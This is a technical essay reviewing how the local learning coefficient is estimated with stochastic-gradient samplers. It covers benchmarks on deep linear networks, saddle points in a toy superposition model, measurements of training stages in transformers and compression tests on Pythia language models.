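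Lau and colleagues choose the step size ε using a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which corrects for the finite step size by rejecting some steps. They calculate the probability that MALA would accept each step and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. They advise increasing ε when acceptance is too low, but ε should be decreased. They also recommend sampling until the loss along the path stops rising, since even a slow upward trend can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated.

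Lau and colleagues compared SGLD directly with MALA on a small ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty units and ten outputs, using data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The two samplers gave similar estimates at every size, and SGLD was much faster on large data sets. However, the comparison is a weak test of how minibatch noise affects the estimates, because the labels were generated by the network at w* without any noise. Every example therefore has zero loss gradient at w*, so the minibatch gradient has no error there.

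Rescaling ReLU weights leaves λ(w*) unchanged, so Lau and colleagues also tested whether it leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate stayed constant up to statistical error over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but they had to adjust the step size for each group of weights by hand to match the rescaling. This adjustment accounts for most of the agreement, because it makes the sampler follow essentially the same path in the new coordinates, apart from the effect of the penalty. Without it, the sampler would need extremely small steps.

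### Tests on deep linear networks

Aoyagi's formula for the global coefficient of deep linear networks made a test at large scale possible. Furman and Lau first reported it, and Lau and colleagues include it in their paper. They generated networks in six size classes:

| Parameters, roughly | Layers | Widths | Samples n | Step size ε | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
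| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

For each network, they drew the number of layers and each width uniformly from the ranges shown, and the matrix entries from a standard normal distribution. With probability ½, they then reduced a matrix to a random rank. The resulting weights served as both the truth and w*. Each coordinate of the inputs was uniform between −10 and 10, and the labels were the network's exact outputs. The sampler used minibatches of 500 and γ = 1, and they averaged over only the last 10% of each path.

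In a second version of the test, they trained each network for 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum and estimated the coefficient at the trained weights. They conclude that the estimates are accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters, at both the constructed and the trained weights. Both papers plot the relative errors but give no averages in the text. Some runs diverged because the step size was the same for all networks in a class.

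The penalty can hardly have affected these runs. In the largest class εT is 0.001, so noise moves a weight by only about 0.03 in a flat direction over the whole run, whereas a penalty with γ = 1 allows a standard deviation of 1. The short path kept the sampler near w*, but it was also too short for directions with a curvature below about 0.01, which each contribute less than half of the full ½.

Exact labels also make the test at trained weights easier. Without label noise, the empirical and population losses have the same minima once the inputs span the input space, so the weights cannot overfit. This addresses Lau and colleagues' concern about using the same data to find the weights and to estimate the coefficient. With noise, the effect of reusing the data depends on the model. In a regular model with d parameters and a realizable truth, the estimate at the population minimum averages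 (d/2)(1 − β), which is 7% too low for a million samples. At the empirical minimum it is d/2, so reusing the data removes the bias.

### Agreement with the global value

These tests compare the coefficient estimated at one parameter with the minimum coefficient over all optimal parameters. The two values are guaranteed to agree only if every optimum has the same coefficient. This holds when the true map has the highest rank the widths allow, for example when no matrix has reduced rank. No matrix has reduced rank in about a quarter of the draws with two matrices, and in about one in 32 with five.

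Otherwise, even a perfect estimator can give a value above the global one, as in the earlier example with an invertible matrix and one of reduced rank. If both matrices have width d and the second has rank r, the gap is about (d − r)²/8. If r is uniform between 0 and d, the local value exceeds the global one by about 10% on average, and by a third when r = 0. An estimate that matches the global value in such a case is too low. A difference of 10% is hard to see on a logarithmic plot that covers many orders of magnitude.

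The tests therefore show that the method finds the right order of magnitude in very large degenerate models and tracks differences between architectures, but not that it can distinguish two optima of the same network. They also include no minimum with excess loss, because every constructed parameter reproduces the truth.

### Tests against exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland designed a benchmark with known exact local values, using deep linear networks with layers of equal width d and up to 100 million parameters. They construct two kinds of optimal parameter. At the "special" ones, the local coefficient equals its global minimum. Each matrix starts as a diagonal matrix with r ones and zeros elsewhere, where r is at most d/2. Random changes of basis between the layers then hide this structure without changing the coefficient.

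A "generic" parameter is built from matrices of different random ranks, with ones in shuffled positions. The ranks of all products of neighbouring matrices determine the local coefficient. Calculating it requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limits these networks to about 10,000 parameters.

They tested SGLD and four other samplers. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD adapt the step size for each weight, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do. The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, add momentum. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a substantial share of SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between networks. They also ranked networks by their true coefficients more reliably, which matters to researchers who follow changes during training.

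The errors depend on whether the optimum is generic or special. SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic optima but consistently too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers' estimates were too high at generic optima, though with less variance. Estimates from all samplers varied more at special optima. Two estimates from the same network can therefore differ partly because of the sampler, even when the settings are identical.

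Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum of d/2, where d is the number of parameters, by orders of magnitude, whereas Adam-SGLD's estimates get worse gradually. Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated coefficients for single attention heads of a four-layer language model, for which no exact values exist. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, unlike SGLD, which at large step sizes could return incorrect but plausible estimates with no sign of a problem.

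Deep linear networks cover only some kinds of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the local coefficients of these networks always equal half the local codimension of the zero set. In other models, the coefficient can be much lower than half the codimension. For example, in the polynomial network that computes ba^p x^p, the codimension is 1 everywhere on the zero set, but the coefficient at a = 0 is 1/(2p). The benchmark does not test whether a sampler can accurately estimate the coefficient at such points.

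### Minibatch noise and the choice of settings

The estimator multiplies every error in the loss by nβ. Minibatch noise averages out of the mean loss over many steps, but the subtracted loss has to be accurate. Cai shows this on K = u², with noise of standard deviation 0.002 in each evaluation and nβ = 10,000. Subtracting the true minimum gives 0.53, the correct answer at Cai's step size. Subtracting the lowest noisy loss on the path gives 11, because the lowest of thousands of noisy values is far too low.

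Cai avoids the subtraction by using an estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which is (nβ)² times the variance of the loss under the tempered posterior. This works because adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance. According to Cai, Imai proved that this estimator also converges to the learning coefficient under the usual assumptions. With minibatches, however, evaluation noise adds to the variance, and the estimator gives 6.8 in the same example. Cai therefore evaluates the loss several times at each set of weights, estimates the noise from the spread of these values, and subtracts it. The corrected estimate is 0.58, compared with a correct value of 0.55 for this estimator.

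In MNIST networks after 40 epochs, this correction removed 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. The variance estimator also has a drawback at points that are not minima, where a slope g in a flat direction adds (nβg)²/γ to the estimate instead of subtracting it. The estimate therefore stays positive, with no indication that the definition does not apply.

Cai also varied the step size and the penalty on K = u²v², where the correct value is 0.43. Cai centred the penalty at (0.2, 0.2), slightly away from the zero set, and subtracted the true minimum loss. Increasing the step size from a fiftieth of the standard setting to twice the standard raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.45. Steps ten times larger than the largest in this range gave 0.57. Steps ten times smaller than the smallest gave 3.3, because the path was too short to settle. The loss at the centre of the penalty is only 0.0016 above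 the minimum, but subtracting that loss instead, as the usual estimator does, would lower each of these estimates by 16.

The penalty strength γ had little effect in this example when it was at most 1, with estimates between 0.39 and 0.40. At γ = 25 the estimate fell to 0.33, and at γ = 400 it rose to 1.7, because the penalty held the sampler away from the zero set.

Cai found no such stable range for the MNIST networks. At epoch 40, the corrected variance estimate rose from 65 to 180, 463 and then 840 as the width of the penalty doubled three times, reducing γ by a factor of 64 overall. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when a sampler works poorly, but they used 100 for their own MNIST and language models. Estimates from different values of γ are comparable only if one has checked that changing γ does not affect them.

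The inverse temperature β affects the estimate in a similar way. The quadratic formula depends only on the ratio nβ/γ, so halving β has the same effect as doubling γ. For other losses, β also determines how far above the minimum the sampler measures. For the earlier loss K = w⁴ + 0.001w², without a penalty, the estimate rises from near 1/4 to near 1/2 as nβ increases past a million. Lau and colleagues used β = 1/log n for the deep linear networks but 1/log 100 for the language model, where 100 was the training minibatch size. Watanabe's theorem allows any constant factor in β as n goes to infinity, but at a fixed n, different constants can give different estimates.

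## Measurements on networks during training

The estimator returns a number for any weights, even where the local learning coefficient is undefined. Researchers have applied it to checkpoints from every stage of training. Most of these are probably not minima, because the loss still has a nonzero gradient or decreases in some direction. At such points, the meaning of the number depends on the weights and on the sampler's settings and path length.

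### A model with known critical points

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tracked the training of a network small enough that they could classify many of its critical points. It is an autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. It compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them as f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). In each example only one input is nonzero, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network has 18 parameters, since W has six two-dimensional columns and b has six biases.

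At many critical points the arrows form a regular polygon, and each corner represents one input. For three of these points Chen and colleagues calculated the exact coefficient:

| Critical point | Loss | Exact λ | Estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| pentagon, sixth output constant at 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

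At the pentagon, the output does not change if the sixth arrow and its bias vary slightly, or if all the arrows rotate together slightly. The loss is quadratic in the other 14 directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7. In the other two rows, only the rotation leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is quadratic in 17 directions and λ = 17/2.

Both pentagons are local minima with excess loss. For the second, Chen and colleagues find that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive except one, which is zero because of the rotational symmetry. We can therefore read these estimates as estimates of the local learning coefficient. The estimates are 6 to 17% too high, and they differ by 0.9 between two points whose exact coefficients are equal.

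### An estimate at a saddle

The same table lists estimates for many square arrangements, for which no exact values are known with six inputs. Some of these are saddles. Suppose that large negative biases switch off five outputs and that the remaining output is constant at 1/12, with its arrow at zero. Let u be this arrow and s the sum of the other five, which is also zero at the critical point. If both move, the loss changes by u·s/72 plus a multiple of |u|². Moving the other five arrows adds no separate term because their outputs are off. The loss therefore falls when s points opposite to u and is much longer.

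The local learning coefficient does not exist here, yet the reported estimate is 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The quadratic formula for short paths explains this estimate. With this row's settings (n = 5,000, γ = 0.1, a step size of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps), the bias of the constant output contributes 0.50. If the switched-off arrows of the square have length 1, the directions involving u and s add only 0.07, because the path is too short for the sampler to find where the loss decreases. With much shorter arrows, the sum would be slightly negative. When two outputs are constant instead of one, the reported estimate is 1.00, as expected if each bias contributes ½.

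Chen and colleagues also discarded every chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point. This rule removes chains that have moved away from a local minimum, but when the starting point is a saddle, it removes the evidence that the definition of the local learning coefficient does not apply.

They chose the step size by hand for each group of points, and it is a hundred times larger for the highest estimates than for the lowest. A direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.13 to the estimate at the smallest step size and the full ½ at the largest. Part of the difference between the rows may therefore come from the sampler. The estimates still rank the points with known values correctly, apart from the tie.

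### The toy model in training

Nobody knows in advance which critical point a network will reach next during training, so Chen and colleagues used n = 1,000, γ = 1, a step size of 0.001 and 500 steps throughout. They started stochastic gradient descent near a square arrangement so that it would pass through points of high loss. The loss curves had long plateaus at the values of the known critical points, and the estimated local learning coefficient jumped whenever the loss dropped from one plateau to the next. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus again matched known critical points, and those with lower loss had higher estimates.

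The estimates were negative at some of the high-loss plateaus. Chen and colleagues attribute this to chains that escape to a region of lower loss, but they still consider the order of the estimates correct. That order is weak evidence about degeneracy. Once a chain escapes, its estimate is roughly −nβ times the drop in loss, and nβ is 145 here, so a drop of 0.1 gives about −14. The loss can drop further from a higher plateau, and in this model the high-loss points are also the degenerate ones. Estimates that measured only the remaining drop in loss would therefore produce much the same order.

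The estimates at the pentagons and the hexagon do not have this problem, so the curve's rise over the later plateaus reflects a real increase in λ. Its rise over the earliest plateaus may reflect only how easily the sampler can continue the training.

### Linear networks passing saddles

Furman and Lau avoided negative estimates by measuring the divergence from the network's own output. Their networks learned the linear map with diagonal entries 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 from 10,000 noiseless examples. The initial weights were small, with variance H^(−1.5) for hidden layers of width H. Jacot and colleagues had shown that training from such small weights passes near a series of saddles, where the network computes maps of increasing rank. The estimate rose each time the training loss dropped.

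The exact own-output coefficient is constant during such a run, so the rise reflects the scale that the sampler explored in its 100 steps of size 10⁻⁶. Over a path this short, a direction contributes at least half of its full ½ only if its curvature is above about 6. Directions that involve a learned component of the map have higher curvature than this, at least with unit noise, while those that involve only unlearned components are nearly flat. A network that has learned rank k has k(10 − k) independent directions of the first kind. Counting ½ for each, the estimate should rise through 4.5, 8, 10.5 and 12 to 12.5 as k goes from 1 to 5.

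The measurement therefore tracks the rank of the learned map, which Furman and Lau wanted to detect, and not a local learning coefficient of the training loss. They also note that the training loss and the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) show the same transitions in these networks, so one can find the transitions without the estimate.

### Transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed measurements during training, made on two transformers. The first is a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The second has about 50,000 parameters and performs linear regression in context. It sees pairs (x, y) that follow an unknown linear rule and has to predict y for a new x.

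They estimated the coefficient at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of training time is close to zero. These plateaus divide the training into stages. Separate measurements of the language model's behaviour changed from stage to stage:

| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | learns which token tends to follow which |
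| 900–6,500 | learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
| 6,500–17,000 | forms induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text |

The first four stages appeared in all five training runs, which used different random seeds, and the last stage split further in three of them. The regression model went through five stages in every run. Hoogland and colleagues point out that the boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints, the tolerance for treating a slope as zero and the use of logarithmic time. Once these are fixed, finding the boundaries requires no further judgment.

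In an appendix, they admit that the checkpoints are typically not local minima. They call it "*a priori* quite surprising" that the estimator works far from any minimum, since one would expect the sampler to move towards lower loss. But with a strong enough penalty, their estimates were stable throughout training. They suggest that the estimate may belong to a different potential, which has a critical point at the current weights, and leave this idea to future work.

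The divergence from the network's own output is one potential with this property, but the sampler uses the ordinary loss plus the penalty instead. Its settings show what it can measure.

### What the penalty tolerates

By the quadratic formula, γ/(nβ) is the limit of the negative curvature that the penalty tolerates, and also the positive curvature at which a direction counts half. A gradient of length g lowers the estimate by at most (nβg)²/γ if no curvature is negative. The reported settings give:

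| Measurement | nβ | γ | γ/(nβ) | Largest effect of a gradient of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, known critical points | 587 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 34,000 |
| Toy model, during training | 145 | 1 | 0.007 | 210 |
| Regression transformer | 67 | 67 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Two-layer language model | 22 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.05 |

(For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues give γ = 100 in the text but 200 in a table, which would double the limit to 9.2.)

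The toy model's samplers stop long before a gradient could have the full effect shown in the last column, but almost nothing keeps them from descending. If the switched-off arrows are no longer than 1, the saddle with one constant output has a curvature between about −0.02 and −0.2 in its steepest downward direction. Both limits for the toy model are smaller in magnitude than this. With the settings used during training, a curvature of −0.2 is enough to carry the sampler away from the saddle within its 500 steps.

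At the other extreme, a gradient of length 1 would lower the language model's estimate by only about 5, and the sampler would escape from a saddle only if the Hessian had an eigenvalue below −4.6. Hoogland and colleagues report the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian for the regression model, but testing for an escape would require the most negative eigenvalue.

In exchange for this stability, the estimate undercounts directions of low curvature. In the language model, a direction with curvature 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the estimate, although at a minimum it adds ½ to the local learning coefficient. The estimate is close to a count of the directions with curvature above about 5, with a smaller weight for the others. This count is meaningful at any checkpoint, whether or not it is a minimum, but it is a local learning coefficient only if the loss has hardly any directions of intermediate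 curvature or higher-order degeneracy.

Hoogland and colleagues argue that their estimates capture more than curvature because the estimates do not follow the Hessian. In the regression model, the Hessian trace began to fall at about step 20,000 while the estimate was still rising. Both later fell together until the trace began to rise at about step 120,000. The Hessian statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries. But the trace can also fall while the estimate rises when the loss is purely quadratic. With a limit of 1, a direction with curvature h contributes ½h/(h + 1) to the estimate. If the largest curvature falls from 1,000 to 500, the trace drops by 500 and the estimate by 0.0005. If a thousand small curvatures also rise from 0.1 to 0.2, they add only 100 to the trace but 38 to the estimate. The comparison therefore shows that the estimate differs from the trace, but not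 whether it detects higher-order degeneracy.

### Compression of language models

No exact coefficients are known for large language models, so Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked estimates independently by comparing them with how well a model survives compression. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a public family with saved checkpoints. Their main compression method was quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels. For each checkpoint they found the smallest number of levels n_q at which the loss rises by no more than 0.5 nats.

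Within each model, n_q increased with the estimate, and a straight line fitted the relation with R² of at least 0.98 over a selected range of checkpoints. The study excludes checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training appears to have been unstable.

Training time could explain much of this agreement, since any two quantities that grow steadily during training will correlate. In the larger models the estimate rises smoothly with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues observe that n_q looks similar when they plot it against the step instead of the estimate. A stronger test would compare checkpoints between which the estimate falls as training continues.

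The theoretical argument for the relation is also loose at this tolerance. A model with d parameters needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight to keep the loss from rising by more than ε, according to the paper's formula. For ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, and since λ is at most d/2, the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. The rounding scheme needs at least four levels, or two bits, so most of the measured number of bits must come from terms that the formula leaves out, such as the constant in the volume law. The formula also makes the number of bits, log₂ n_q, linear in λ, whereas the results section reports a linear relation for n_q itself.

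A simpler reason to expect a correlation is that quantization experiments and the sampler both perturb all the weights and measure the rise in loss. Their agreement supports reading the estimate as a measure of robustness at a finite scale, rather than as the exponent that applies as loss differences approach zero.

Other perturbations gave mixed results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with higher estimates mostly tolerated less compression, but the curve for the largest model flattened late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected relation. Adding noise of the same size to all weights gave no clear relation, possibly because the weights change in size during training. When attention heads were removed, the loss curves were too irregular to compare.

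The sampler uses γ = 300 and nβ = 30, so its limit is 10, higher than for any of the smaller models. It also adapts the step size to each weight, and the base step size falls from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest. The settings are the same for all checkpoints of one model but differ between model sizes. Urdshals and colleagues name the sensitivity to settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

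### Image classifiers trained in different ways

Lau and colleagues used the estimator to compare ResNet18 image classifiers at the end of training on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum tended to give lower estimates. Many researchers believe that these choices steer training towards simpler solutions, and Urdshals and colleagues cite the result as a sanity check for the estimator.

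The same choices also add noise to training, and a noisier run usually stops further above the nearest minimum, which by itself lowers the estimate. With the 50,000 training images and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 4,600, so a network that stops 0.01 nats higher above its minimum gets an estimate about 46 lower, even if both minima have the same coefficient. The reported effect is in the same direction, so it could come from a lower coefficient or from stopping further above the minimum. Lowering the learning rate at the end of every run until the loss stops falling, and then estimating again, could separate the two explanations.

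### Comparing checkpoints under fixed settings

Researchers who use these estimates often concede that the absolute values are unreliable, and rely on comparisons between checkpoints. They argue that the sampler's errors should largely cancel if its settings stay the same. Hoogland and colleagues strengthen these comparisons by restarting the random number generator before each estimate, so that the sampler uses the same noise and minibatches at every checkpoint. This makes the curves smoother.

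Keeping the settings fixed removes only the errors that do not depend on the checkpoint. The slope of the loss, its negative curvature and the share of directions below the penalty's limit all change during training. Hoogland and colleagues warn that settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge earlier in training. On the opposing view, a change in the estimate can therefore come from degeneracy, slope or the interaction of the landscape with the settings, and the curve alone is not enough to identify which.

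The evidence favours different explanations for different studies. On the highest plateaus of the toy model, the negative values show that descent dominates. For the two-layer language model, slope is an unlikely explanation, because lowering the estimate by 118 would require a gradient of length 5, and gradients of this size are unusual outside the earliest steps. A change in that model's estimate most likely reflects a change in the number of steep directions. This number is informative, since the stages agree across seeds and with independent measurements of what the model has learned. This agreement does not show that λ itself changed, because any statistic that responds to a new circuit would agree with the same measurements.

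A difference in λ between two checkpoints should persist when the penalty γ is varied. If the checkpoints keep their order over a wide range of γ, the threshold at which directions begin to count is not responsible for the difference. The values themselves can still shift a great deal, as Cai's MNIST estimates did. Hoogland and colleagues varied the settings over a grid for final checkpoints and checked the chosen settings on some earlier checkpoints, mainly to find values at which the sampler neither diverges nor escapes.

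A second test would compare the usual estimate with one that uses the network's own outputs as labels, at the same checkpoint and with the same settings. Using the network's outputs removes the slope, so a large difference would suggest an effect from slope, negative curvature or the network's remaining errors. For measurements during training, Furman and Lau used only the estimate based on the network's outputs, while the transformer and toy-model curves use the usual one.

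### Stochastic gradient descent and the posterior

If training resembled sampling from the posterior, a network would first stay near degenerate points with high loss and later move to less degenerate points with lower loss. The staircases in the toy model resemble this pattern. Chen and colleagues compared the staircases with the posterior, which they sampled with a standard Monte Carlo method for ten data sets at each sample size.

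The posterior moved from the pentagon to the hexagon between 600 and 700 samples. The free energy formula predicts this transition at 601 samples if it includes a constant for the prior density at each point, and at about 445 if it doesn't. The calculation omits the other bounded terms, so the agreement is less exact than it looks. The likelihood printed in the paper also contains a factor of ½ that is missing from the loss values. With this factor the prediction would be about 1,300, so the match depends on the sampler having used the loss without it.

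Stochastic gradient descent never made this transition from pentagon to hexagon in their experiments. They trained on 1,000 examples. At that sample size the hexagon already has the higher posterior probability, by about 7 nats according to their formula, but the runs that reached a pentagon stayed there or moved to the variant with a constant sixth output. That variant is a local minimum in every direction except the rotation, so gradient descent stays near it whatever its local learning coefficient is.

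Chen and colleagues therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the hypothesis is that the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. The reverse need not hold. They checked this for the transitions they had observed by comparing free energy curves. The curves cross in the right order for most of the transitions. For two, the crossing would occur at sample sizes so small that the analysis is inconclusive. Several of the curves use estimated coefficients for the square arrangements, where the estimates are least reliable.

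The hypothesis is also easy to satisfy. If the loss decreases and the coefficient increases, the curves cross at some n unless the constants prevent it. Any training process that moves from simple solutions to more accurate and more complicated ones would therefore satisfy it, whether or not degeneracy slows the process. Plateaus at critical points are not evidence for a preference either, because the gradient is small near every critical point. To show that degeneracy slows training, one would have to compare the time spent near points with similar loss and similar slopes of escape but different coefficients.

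The regression transformer is a possible counterexample, because the estimate of λ falls in its third stage. If the loss also falls and the estimates reflect λ, both leading terms of the free energy are lower for the later weights. Apart from constant terms, the posterior would then not prefer the earlier weights at any sample size. Hoogland and colleagues allow for such cases through the lower-order terms, and they say that the connection between the Bayesian process and the stages of training "remains to be understood".
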